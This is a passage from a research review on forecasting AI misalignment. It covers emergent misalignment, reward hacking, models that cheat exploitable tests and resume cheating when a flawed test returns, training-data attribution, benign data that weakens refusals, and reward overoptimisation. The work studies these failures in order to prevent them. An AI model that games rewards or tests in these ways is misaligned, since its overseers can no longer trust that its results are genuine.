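Another explanation is that broad misbehaviour is easier to learn than narrow misbehaviour. A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or to give bad advice in general. Soligo and colleagues compared these two solutions in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to reach, judging by measures of efficiency and stability.

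This fits the trade-off in the free-energy formula, where a simpler solution can beat a more accurate one. It is also a useful warning that bad data in narrow fine-tuning can do damage beyond the task being trained. But the explanation came after other researchers had discovered emergent misalignment, and knowing that training generally favors broad solutions isn't enough to predict how much data it takes to make a particular model go wrong.

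In *The geometry of alignment collapse* (2026), Springer and colleagues measured the overlap between the directions in which fine-tuning moves a model and the directions to which its alignment is most sensitive, and used it to try to predict alignment scores. This approach is attractive because it could show that a dataset about cooking, for example, is risky even though nothing in it looks harmful.

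Zhang and colleagues studied a related overlap, between the activations that training questions and test questions produce before any fine-tuning. They expected fine-tuning to shift activations more similarly on test questions that overlapped more with the training questions. At one layer of a Qwen model, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how well the shifts on training questions could reconstruct the shifts on test questions, compared with about 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, the 84% dropped to about 26%. The measure also predicts only where activations will move, and they can move a long way without the model's answers becoming harmful.

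### Training loss as a gauge

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether a much simpler quantity, the loss on the fine-tuning data, tracks broad misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on insecure code and on bad financial, medical and car-maintenance advice. In most cases, each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment. Human-written data also caused broad misalignment. Even the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum produced some, although the most downvoted answers produced more.

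If misalignment depended on the route training takes, a developer might avoid it by changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the training steps at each point. The researchers tried several schedules for one Qwen model and one dataset of risky financial advice. Some lowered the step size smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. They then looked for any run that had learned the narrow task better than another run but still scored higher on alignment.

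On the 24 original test questions, scores differed between training schedules by up to 17 points out of 100, so choosing the right schedule seemed to offer a way to avoid the problem. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the largest difference was only about 2 points, which indicates that the earlier differences were mostly noise from a small test. The experiment covered only one combination of model and data, so some other schedule might still work elsewhere, but these results give developers no reason to expect to find it easily.

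Training loss is a convenient gauge because everyone who fine-tunes a model sees it. Across the different schedules, its correlation with alignment scores was 0.84 on the 320 harmful questions and 0.51 on 200 everyday questions. But forecasting from the loss requires measurements of misalignment at several earlier points, so it can help predict how much worse a known problem will get but can't be used to detect a new one.

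Activations recorded before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50% of the variation in later alignment scores. The researchers summarised each question by how strongly its activation pointed along 150 random directions, so they didn't need to know which features mattered. This method is also limited, because it predicts scores for individual questions. It could show a tester which questions to check in a model that is about to go wrong, but not whether a particular dataset will make it go wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that if the starting model alone settled the outcome, every dataset would produce nearly the same scores, but they found larger differences between datasets.

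### Knowledge that was never there

If fixes fail because the model retains the old behaviour, a developer could try to prevent the model from learning it in the first place. For *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological hazards out of the pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. According to Barez and colleagues, the filtered models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and it was difficult to bring out through adversarial fine-tuning. Unlearning after pretraining, by contrast, may suppress the behaviour without removing the knowledge.

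The theory of reversion predicts this difference, because a filtered model has no hazardous knowledge to return to. It has to learn the material from scratch, like the control that eventually caught up in the plot-twist experiment by Jain and colleagues. Filtering should therefore make the knowledge harder to add later, but someone with enough of the right data could still teach it to the model.

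Filtering also suits some problems better than others. Developers can identify documents about culturing pathogens, but a tendency to flatter people is harder to filter out because it is spread thinly over a huge amount of ordinary writing. Developers also have to decide what to remove before pretraining, when mistakes are expensive. Removing data can have side effects. In one experiment described by Barez and colleagues, deleting some people's personal information from the training data made a model memorise more of the personal information that remained.

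### Early signs of reward hacking

Reinforcement learning offers a better chance to forecast failure, because training can go on for hundreds or thousands of steps before the failure becomes obvious. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) compared answers to the same prompt at successive RLHF checkpoints of models about the size of GPT-2. Abahana counted a change as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while a separate AI judge's helpfulness score fell. In one case, an answer about tax software went from naming real products to recommending imaginary ones, and its reward increased.

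A logistic regression then predicted these changes from the earlier checkpoint alone, with an AUC-ROC of 0.821. Its inputs were the scores at that checkpoint, the reward model's uncertainty, the model's drift from its starting point, and the length and repetitiveness of the answer.

Its precision was only 0.167. The reported rates imply about 180 alarms, 30 of them correct, on a test set of 576 changes, with another 8 cases of reward hacking missed. Abahana reasonably recommends using the scores to decide which answers deserve a closer look. The results don't show that a method fitted to one training run would work on another, because he split the data at random, so the same prompts and runs could appear in both sets. The study also had only 64 prompts.

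Some of what the method predicted may also have been noise in the judge's scores rather than reward hacking. The strongest predictor in the regression was a high score from the judge at the earlier checkpoint. An answer that the judge happened to rate generously is likely to score lower next time, whatever the training does, and a lower score is half of the definition of reward hacking here. The judge scored each answer only once, so we can't tell from the data how much of the result comes from this effect.

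Other diagnostics work only once the problem has started. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) compares how quickly a model's reward rises on training problems and on held-out ones. The ratio of the two rates stays near 1 when they rise together, but falls towards 0 once the model is exploiting the training signal. A developer can then stop the run.

### Predicting backwards

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for studying training. Developers fine-tune an unwanted behaviour away without asking why it developed, and the fixes turn out to be brittle. The paper compares this to film-makers leaving problems on set to "fix in post". It proposes judging progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before its training finishes, then whether they can redirect a run that is going wrong, and ultimately whether they can design training that reliably produces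 the properties they want.

Models of training dynamics have had some success. Laboratories routinely predict pretraining loss from a model's size and computing budget, and use the prediction to notice when a run is going badly. In work on memorisation, partly trained checkpoints of a model were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which passages it would memorise. This suggests that the course of training contains information that the end points don't. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a fitted curve can predict well without explaining anything.

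The survey by Barez and colleagues is less encouraging about early warning. It concludes that nearly all demonstrations that internal changes come before changes in behaviour are retrospective, like the progress measures for grokking. Biderman, Barez and Naomi Saphra contributed to both papers, so some of the people who most want a science of training also think it hasn't yet been shown to provide warnings.

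Working backwards makes signals easy to find, but it also hides false alarms. Researchers tend to study runs in which something happened, so they rarely learn how often the same measure changes without anything following. Repeating the training with different random starting points would help. According to the survey, capabilities usually appear at similar stages across such runs, but some runs differ substantially.

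### Forecasts that came first

Three studies from 2026 come closer to real forecasts of reward hacking. In the earliest, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models with an automatic test that could be cheated. At each checkpoint, they asked the model whether a given solution solved the problem, whether the test would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. Two other AI models graded the replies. The grades rose before cheating became common, and checkpoints with high grades but little cheating were followed by ones that cheated a lot.

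One experiment by Beigi and colleagues closely resembles a failed fix. When they replaced the flawed test with a sound one, the model largely stopped cheating, but its grades stayed high. When they brought back the flawed test, the model quickly started cheating again. A behavioural test during the honest period would have suggested that the problem was gone. They identified the pattern from a series of checkpoints, so it still needs a trial in which someone records a forecast in advance.

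Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, predict when cheating will take over in a run that hasn't started. Their simulator ignores the network's weights. For each training problem, it keeps track of the shares of answers that are correct, cheating or something else. In simplified form, it updates these shares S after each batch of answers B by

S_next ∝ α(B) × S + β(B)

where α strengthens or weakens existing habits and β adds new ones. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. The simulator learns α and β from a few completed runs.

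After learning from ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the simulator predicted the step at which half of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers would be cheating. Across eight training set-ups that were not in its training data, the median prediction was off by 11.3% on average, or about 23 steps for a failure at step 200. Estimates from five real runs of the same set-up had a larger error, 23.5%. Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems, and new runs confirmed that this order delayed the point at which cheating took over by 96.6%.

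The simulator needs reference runs in which models have already found the loophole in the same environment, and a detector that can recognise it. So it can predict when a known form of cheating will spread, but it can't predict a form that nobody has seen.

Choosing the reference data carefully matters because a simple count of early cheating can mislead. Deng and colleagues found that a model which cheated more at the start could take longer to be overrun by cheating, depending on how they trained it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, kept the training method fixed and asked which of several loopholes a model would exploit first. Their model had 1.5 billion parameters and solved mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge of its answers. For each type of bad answer, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge wrongly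 accepted it. With 256 answers per training step, the result is

exposure = 256 × production rate × false acceptance rate

A type of answer that the model gives 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A type that the model gives only 0.5% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The first type should become common sooner, although the judge is better at spotting it.

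In the 12 main runs where the model exploited a loophole, the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure. Using the judge's error rate alone would have identified the right loophole in only six. The researchers then recorded predictions for ten further runs before training began. In four of these, they blocked one loophole with a rule, as a developer would when patching a known flaw, and predicted which one the model would exploit next. They were right in three of those four runs and in all six of the others, which had only two loopholes each.

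For all nine correct predictions, the exploitation also began within the range of steps recorded beforehand, so these count as full advance warnings. In the six runs with two loopholes, however, the failure came after only 62 to 73% of the number of steps in the central estimate, so a developer who relied on that estimate would have acted too late.

These forecasts rest on a simple account of training. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, that answer gets a push of about 2.5 units, but if it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. A bad answer that the judge accepts should therefore be reinforced most on hard problems, where few of the other answers are correct. In the main runs, the model exploited loopholes only on hard problems.

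Lyu and colleagues tested this under favourable conditions. They had planted the bad answers in the model's earlier fine-tuning data, and without this step the model exploited nothing within 300 training steps. They also had a list of loopholes to measure. Exposure predicts only the first loophole the model exploits. In four two-loophole runs, the model first exploited the loophole that fooled the judge less often. In three of these runs, the other loophole, whose exposure at the start had been too low to suggest a problem, had replaced it by the end of training.

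## What can the training data reveal before a fix is applied?

Lyu and colleagues could predict which loophole a model would exploit partly because they had planted the bad answers in its training data. Most developers know less about their data, but they usually have it before they train on it, so a warning from the data would come earlier than one from a circuit or a checkpoint. Most research on training-data attribution starts from a model that already misbehaves and works back to the examples responsible. To get advance warning, a developer would have to identify the examples likely to cause misbehavior before it occurs.

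### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to remove the example, train again and compare the two models. Doing this for every example in a large dataset would take too much computation. Influence functions, a statistical tool that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining.

The derivation, which Barez and colleagues give in full, starts from trained weights θ* that minimise the average loss over n examples. At a minimum the loss is flat, so its gradient (the list of its slopes with respect to each weight) is zero. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. This adds ε∇ℓ(z) to the gradient, where ℓ(z) is the loss on that example, and the minimum moves by a small amount Δθ. Near the old minimum, the original gradient grows in proportion to the distance moved, at a rate set by the loss's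 curvature, which the Hessian matrix H records. At the new minimum the two gradients must cancel:

HΔθ + ε∇ℓ(z) ≈ 0, so Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

Let M be any behaviour that can be measured as a number, such as the probability of a harmful answer. Multiplying the shift in the weights by the gradient of M gives the change in M per unit of extra weight:

influence of z on M = −∇M(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Removing an example takes away its 1/n share of the average, so ε is −1/n and the predicted change in M is −1/n times the influence.

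A model with a single weight shows how the influence formula works and where it goes wrong. The model fits one number θ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a loss of ½(x − θ)² for each point x. The best fit is the mean, 4. For the point 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the influence on θ is 6. The formula predicts that removing this point will change the estimate by −¼ × 6 = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The estimate actually falls to 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3, so the formula underestimates the change.

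The predicted change has the right sign but is a quarter too small. With extra weight ε on the 10, the exact answer is

θ = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε)

which is a curve, and the influence function follows a straight line that touches it at ε = 0. For one point among 6,000, the error would be negligible. It becomes important again when researchers remove many points at once. In this simple model, removing a fifth of any dataset moves the mean by 25% more than the influence scores predict. The scores do rank the four points correctly by the effect of removing them, and developers who only want to choose which examples to drop may not need more than a ranking.

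### Making it work for large models

The derivation makes assumptions that large language models don't satisfy. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and the Hessian often can't be inverted reliably. According to Barez and colleagues, the original formula performs poorly in practice.

The usual repair replaces H with G + λI, which can always be inverted. Here G approximates the curvature and is never negative, and λ is a small positive number. The result estimates how the model would change if z counted for more in training while the model stayed close to its current weights and predictions.

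The other difficulty is the size of the curvature matrix, which has p² entries for a model with p weights. A method called K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's part of the matrix with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the stored entries from about 281 trillion to about 34 million. EK-FAC, a more accurate version, has made influence functions usable on models with billions of weights.

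TracIn is simpler and leaves out the curvature altogether. One training step of size η on example z changes the loss on a test example t by about

−η ∇ℓ(t) · ∇ℓ(z)

so z helps the model learn t if the two gradients point in similar directions. TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints. Some recent studies use only the final checkpoint and measure the angle between the gradients.

### Testing the scores by retraining

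Researchers can't tell whether an influence score is right by reading the example, so they test the scores by retraining. They remove the examples with the highest scores, train a new model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned their main model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education. They asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions, ten times each, and another model scored the answers for alignment. They computed influence from the gradient of these answers, giving aligned and misaligned answers opposite signs. This prevents an example from scoring highly just because it taught the model to give advice or write in English.

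They compared the influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier that rates the harmfulness of text without access to the model being trained. WildGuard labelled all the bad advice as unsafe, but with varying confidence, so they ranked the examples by that confidence. For each filter, they trained 12 models with different random seeds. The table shows the results for career advice.

| Which 20% of the examples they removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
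|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random selection | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | Little change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Some examples contributed more to the misalignment than others, and the influence scores partly identified which ones. The effect was larger when the model was trained on only a few examples. Training on the right 5% of the data produced a misalignment rate of 60%, while training on another 5% produced a rate of only 20%. When the researchers sorted the data into ten equal groups by influence score and trained on each separately, the misalignment rate generally rose with the score across the whole range.

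Removing the most influential 20% of examples still left a model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, so a developer who relied on this filter as a fix would have improved the model only slightly. Part of the difference between examples may also come from how well they teach the narrow task. Training on the least influential 20% reduced bad advice within the original subject from about 95% to just under 80%.

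### A harmfulness score does much of the same work

WildGuard did poorly in the table but better elsewhere. It correctly identified which small subsets would produce more misalignment. When the data was divided into ten groups, it ranked them in a similar order to the influence scores, although the differences in misalignment were mostly smaller. Paulo and colleagues conclude that both kinds of score can find the examples that matter.

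This matters for advance warning because WildGuard needs only the text, so a developer could run it before training. The influence scores here came from the answers of a model that was already misaligned. The comparison also put WildGuard at a disadvantage, since every example was harmful and the classifier wasn't built to rank degrees of harm. On a mixture of half good and half bad advice, it separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC-ROC of 0.9998, against 0.917 for the influence scores. The paper reports that filtering with WildGuard then changed the misalignment rate as much as filtering by influence did, but it also reports that influence filtered better, and the two findings are hard to reconcile.

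Neither method explains why some bad advice causes more misalignment than other bad advice. Paulo and colleagues asked a language model to rate the examples for qualities such as subtlety, wrongness and overconfidence. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting by influence.

### Scores that fit one model

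Influence scores computed on a model that has already failed may not reliably screen training data for the next model. Paulo and colleagues tested something close to this with ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. All of them became misaligned on the same kind of data, but the scores often attributed the misalignment to different examples in different models.

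On car advice, the correlation between different models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. On career and education advice, it was sometimes negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model with different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only some of the disagreement. In the retraining tests, filtering OLMo's data with other models' scores generally worked less well than filtering it with OLMo's own. Using scores from a model in the same family didn't clearly help. For Qwen 2.5 7B, scores from the 14B version had only about half the effect of the 7B model's own scores.

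Borrowed scores were still better than nothing in many cases. But a developer using them would get a weaker filter and wouldn't know how much weaker until after training.

### Querying a trait

An influence function needs a behaviour M to query, and a few sample answers may describe that behaviour poorly. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon. The answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions led to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the researchers replaced the answer's loss with the strength of an "evil" direction in the activations, they found examples about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, which were much closer to what they were looking for.

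Concept influence uses the same formula, with M equal to v · a, where v is the direction and a is the activation. The group tested it on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. Filtering by concept influence changed the models' evil scores more predictably than filtering by ordinary influence. Training on the full insecure code dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, but training on a subset chosen by influence gave a score about ten times as high.

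These mixtures make selection easier, because a method can do well just by separating the bad half from the good half. The main comparison included four attribution methods but no content classifier like WildGuard, which separated the two halves of the advice data almost perfectly. Concept influence also uses gradients from the fine-tuned model, so it is a tool for investigating a failure after it happens.

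### Persona vectors as a screen

Kowal and colleagues also derive a simpler method that works before training. It dispenses with the curvature and most of the gradient calculation, and what remains is close to a test that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in activation space associated with a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. To estimate what an example will teach, researchers compare two answers to its prompt x, namely the training answer y and the answer y′ that the model currently gives:

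projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Subtracting the score of the model's own answer helps show how much a training example would change the model. Suppose a prompt asks for a villain's speech, and the training answer scores 3.0 on the evil direction. If the model's own answer scores 2.9, training on the example would barely push the model towards evil. Now suppose a prompt asks for help with a tax form, and the training answer again scores 3.0 but the model's own answer scores 0.2. This example would push the model a long way towards evil. A still simpler method, the vector filter, uses only the training answer's score, so it would score both examples the same.

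On 1,000 examples, the methods took very different amounts of time.

| Method | Time in seconds | Needs the fine-tuned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | Yes |
| Concept influence | 1,170 | Yes |
| Projection difference | 142 | No |
| Vector filter | 57 | No |

The times for the first two exclude the work of inverting the curvature matrix. The faster methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with misaligned opinions and bad medical advice. They did worse when the connection was less direct. On mathematical mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. A developer would most want a warning about this kind of data, because its risk is less obvious than that of a dataset of hateful opinions.

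A trial on ordinary data was more encouraging. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations of which about 2 to 3% are toxic. Training on the full dataset raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. All these evil scores are very low, however, on a scale that runs to 100.

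### Insecure code before and after fine-tuning

Insecure code is a harder case because the training examples contain nothing like the harmful answers the model gives after training. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients could reveal the connection. They used the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples from the original experiments by Betley and colleagues. They scored each example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

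In a misaligned 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, insecure code examples usually scored higher than secure ones, with an AUC-ROC of 0.865. In a misaligned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC-ROC was 0.604. Both results are evidence that insecure code and harmful answers push these models in related directions, even though the texts have little in common.

The control is more informative about advance warning. When Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients in the original models, before any training on insecure code, the scores fell to 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. Mistral's score is below 0.5, which means that secure examples ranked higher than insecure ones slightly more often than not. A developer who filtered Mistral's data this way would have tended to remove more secure examples than insecure ones. The researchers conclude that the relationship appears only after the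 model has become misaligned. Even the control probably benefited somewhat from hindsight, because its harmful answers presumably came from the fine-tuned models.

Transfer between models was uneven here too. Using Qwen's harmful answers with the misaligned Mistral barely changed the score, which was 0.832, but the score fell to 0.247 with Mistral's answers and the misaligned Qwen, which means the ranking was strongly reversed.

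### Harmless-looking data that weakens safety

Screening works better for another kind of failure. Fine-tuning on benign data can weaken a model's refusals, as the experiment by Guo and colleagues with 100 examples showed. In *What's in your safe data?* (2024), Luxi He and colleagues asked whether some benign examples do more of this damage than others. As Reddy and colleagues recount, they preferred examples whose gradients were similar to those of harmful answers and different from those of refusals:

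score(z) = g(z) · g_harmful − g(z) · g_safe

Here g(z) is the example's gradient, and the other two terms are the average gradients for harmful answers and for refusals to the same requests. Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring examples raised the success rate of attacks above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The chosen examples contained nothing harmful, and many were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions.

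Reddy and colleagues applied a similar idea to Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. They compared each example with 43,469 unsafe answers from an existing safety dataset, removed the 20% that matched most closely, and trained other models on the rest. To reduce the computation needed for the comparison, they computed gradients only in the last four blocks of a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and compressed them heavily. Scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight high-end processors.

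The table shows how often an automated attack then succeeded. The attack searches for text that can be added to a harmful request to make a model comply. "Content judge" means a language model removed the 20% of examples it rated least safe. The column for He's method shows results from Reddy's reimplementation.

| Model trained | All data | Random 20% removed | Content judge | He's method | Reddy's method |
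|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

This method screened the data before training, without needing a failed model. Scores from one small Qwen model helped four larger models, three of them from other families. Reddy and colleagues think the method transfers better than the insecure-code signal because it measures a more general relation, between ordinary examples and plainly unsafe answers. The filtered models also did about as well on most tests of ability, and they were slightly better at resisting a different attack that was spread over several turns of conversation.

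The 100 examples that He's method selected could do great damage on their own, yet using the method to remove a fifth of the data barely helped. Finding a few dangerous examples is evidently easier than making the remaining data safe.

It is also unclear why the filtering works. It removed examples with failed computer code and simple word problems at above-average rates, and the researchers suggest that short, direct answers may teach a model the habit of complying immediately, though they stress that this is only a correlation. The method also removed about 40% of two groups of safety examples, including some plain refusals, which suggests that it responds partly to an example's subject. Removing more data eventually made attacks more successful. In Llama 3.2 1B, attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time after 20% of the data was removed, but 39.0% after 40% was removed.

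### From persona features to web pages

Researchers can also ask where a harmful tendency came from. Vetter and colleagues, who found persona features in four open-weight models, searched for web pages that activate them. For each of 23 features that could induce misalignment, they ranked one million pages by the feature's average activation. The highest-ranked pages included stories about villains, accounts of domination and control, and sarcastic commentary on many subjects.

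The models' pretraining data isn't public, so the group used an open collection of similar pages. A page that activates a feature may not have helped create it, and the researchers say that testing this properly would require changing the data during pretraining, which they couldn't afford.

They could test whether fine-tuning on such pages causes misalignment. Training on each feature's top 1,000 pages made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, as the attribution predicted, but the models didn't become coherently misaligned. Reformatting the pages as answers to suitable prompts made little difference. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

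When a language model instead wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same pages, the rate reached 10.4% with little incoherence. Pairs based on random pages produced a rate of 4.0% in the same model, so the subject of the pages mattered as well as the format.

A developer who had screened the original pages with persona features would therefore have raised a false alarm, because the features responded as expected but the behaviour didn't follow. Vetter and colleagues don't know whether the behaviour depended on the question-and-answer form or on the style of model-written text. The forum answers that caused misalignment in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues are evidence for the question-and-answer form, because they were written by humans and, unlike most web pages, were at least replies to a question.

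### Subliminal learning

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud and colleagues used number sequences that could pass on misalignment even after filtering. This is subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that appears unrelated to it. These sequences are therefore a harder test for any screen.

A harmfulness classifier has no harmful content to detect in such data. Projection onto a persona vector might do better because it uses the model's internal response to the numbers, but the difficulties with mathematical mistakes suggest it may not.

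Gradients are the most promising option in principle. If small training steps on the numbers strengthen a trait, the gradients from those numbers must, on average, point in a direction that strengthens it, even if the numbers look harmless. Averaging the gradients over thousands of sequences could reveal a tendency too weak to see in any one of them. But the signal might be absent from the original model and appear only later in training, as it apparently did with insecure code. None of the four 2026 attribution studies tested its method on subliminal data.

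Researchers have since traced the transfer to a small number of divergence tokens, points where a model with the trait would write something different from a model without it. A developer who has both models could search for these points before training, but someone who has only a file of numbers from an unknown source can't. In that case, knowing where the data came from may be a better protection than any analysis of its content, since a developer could refuse data generated by a model they don't trust.

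### What the developer has to know first

All these methods require someone to choose a behaviour to look for. Before February 2025, nobody had a reason to check insecure code for signs that training on it would make a model praise Nazi ideology. When the specific behaviour is unknown, a general direction such as "evil" is a reasonable guess, but it will miss failures that have little to do with evil. Reddy and colleagues also tried only one collection of unsafe answers.

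A developer who can name the behaviour can instead fine-tune a trial copy of the model and test it. For a dataset of 6,000 examples, this may take less effort than computing influence scores, and it shows directly how the data affects that model. Attribution is more useful when the dataset is too large for repeated trials, or when the developer already knows the data causes harm and needs to decide what to remove.

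The developer also needs the data itself, so this method can't warn about fine-tuning that customers will do later on their own computers. Even with the full dataset, a ranking alone can't show whether there is a problem, because every dataset has a most suspicious 20%. To use the scores as a warning, a developer would need to know what scores are typical of datasets that proved harmless, and how often datasets with higher scores caused a failure. The retraining tests measure whether one part of a dataset is worse than another, so they don't provide this information.

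Finally, the scores have to suit the model the developer plans to train. The small Qwen model was good enough to find data that weakens refusals in several other models. For emergent misalignment, the best scores came from the model under study after it had become misaligned, too late for a warning.

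## How far ahead do measured regularities warn?

Developers can sometimes forecast a failure without knowing which circuit or training example causes it. They measure how a behaviour changes with some quantity, such as the amount of optimisation or the number of questions users ask, then fit a curve and extend it. Some of these forecasts have been accurate well beyond the range of the data used to make them. But developers can't tell from the curve when it will stop applying.

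### Over-optimising a reward model

If RLHF optimises a language model too hard for a reward model's score, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Measuring this directly would require people to rate an enormous number of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

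They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights. For both, they measured how far the optimised model π had moved from the starting model π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the optimised model favours answers that the original would rarely give. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √KL, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, the gold score R closely followed

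R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β measures how strongly it hurts later. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2 and returns to zero at d = α/β = 4.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
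| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it in an experiment up to n = 60,000. They describe this as a true advance prediction, which is rare in this field. The extrapolation was shorter than it sounds, because choosing from 60 times as many answers increases d by only about 30%.

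Small errors in the coefficients can move the predicted peak a long way. If a developer underestimated β by 10% in the example, the predicted peak would move from 147 answers to about 380. This mistake would reduce the true reward very little, since it is still 0.99 at 380 answers. The curve is so flat near its peak that a rough forecast is enough to avoid most of the damage.

The two coefficients may reflect different problems. If the proxy's score were just the true reward plus random noise, with both normally distributed, some of the optimisation would go into selecting answers that scored well by chance, but the true reward would keep rising. Such noise therefore can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues expect the fall to come mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps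 rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

A developer cannot easily use the curve, because the gold score is unavailable in real training. The proxy's score is available, but the researchers could not find a formula that fitted it well. The developer would have to pay people to rate answers at several distances from the starting model, then extrapolate from those ratings.

### Do the curves transfer?

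Within the original experiments, the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so results from small proxies helped predict the peak for larger ones. The size of the language model mattered less, and models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did to get a similar improvement, so a developer can't take a safe KL divergence from best-of-n sampling and apply it to reinforcement learning.

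Later studies found the same general shape in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. *RePO* (2025) studied a method that has no reference model from which to measure the distance d. It replaced d with the average margin by which the model favours the better answer in each training pair, and the formula still fitted well. Both papers fitted new coefficients, so the shape of the curve transferred but the location of the peak did not.

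The most recent test asked how the peak depends on the amount of human feedback, which the original study had not been able to describe neatly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. In a simplified model where true rewards are independent and normally distributed, they proved that the gain from optimisation cannot exceed

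σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the true rewards and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this limit, but it can still exploit the proxy's mistakes. The formula therefore suggests how far to optimise for a given amount of data.

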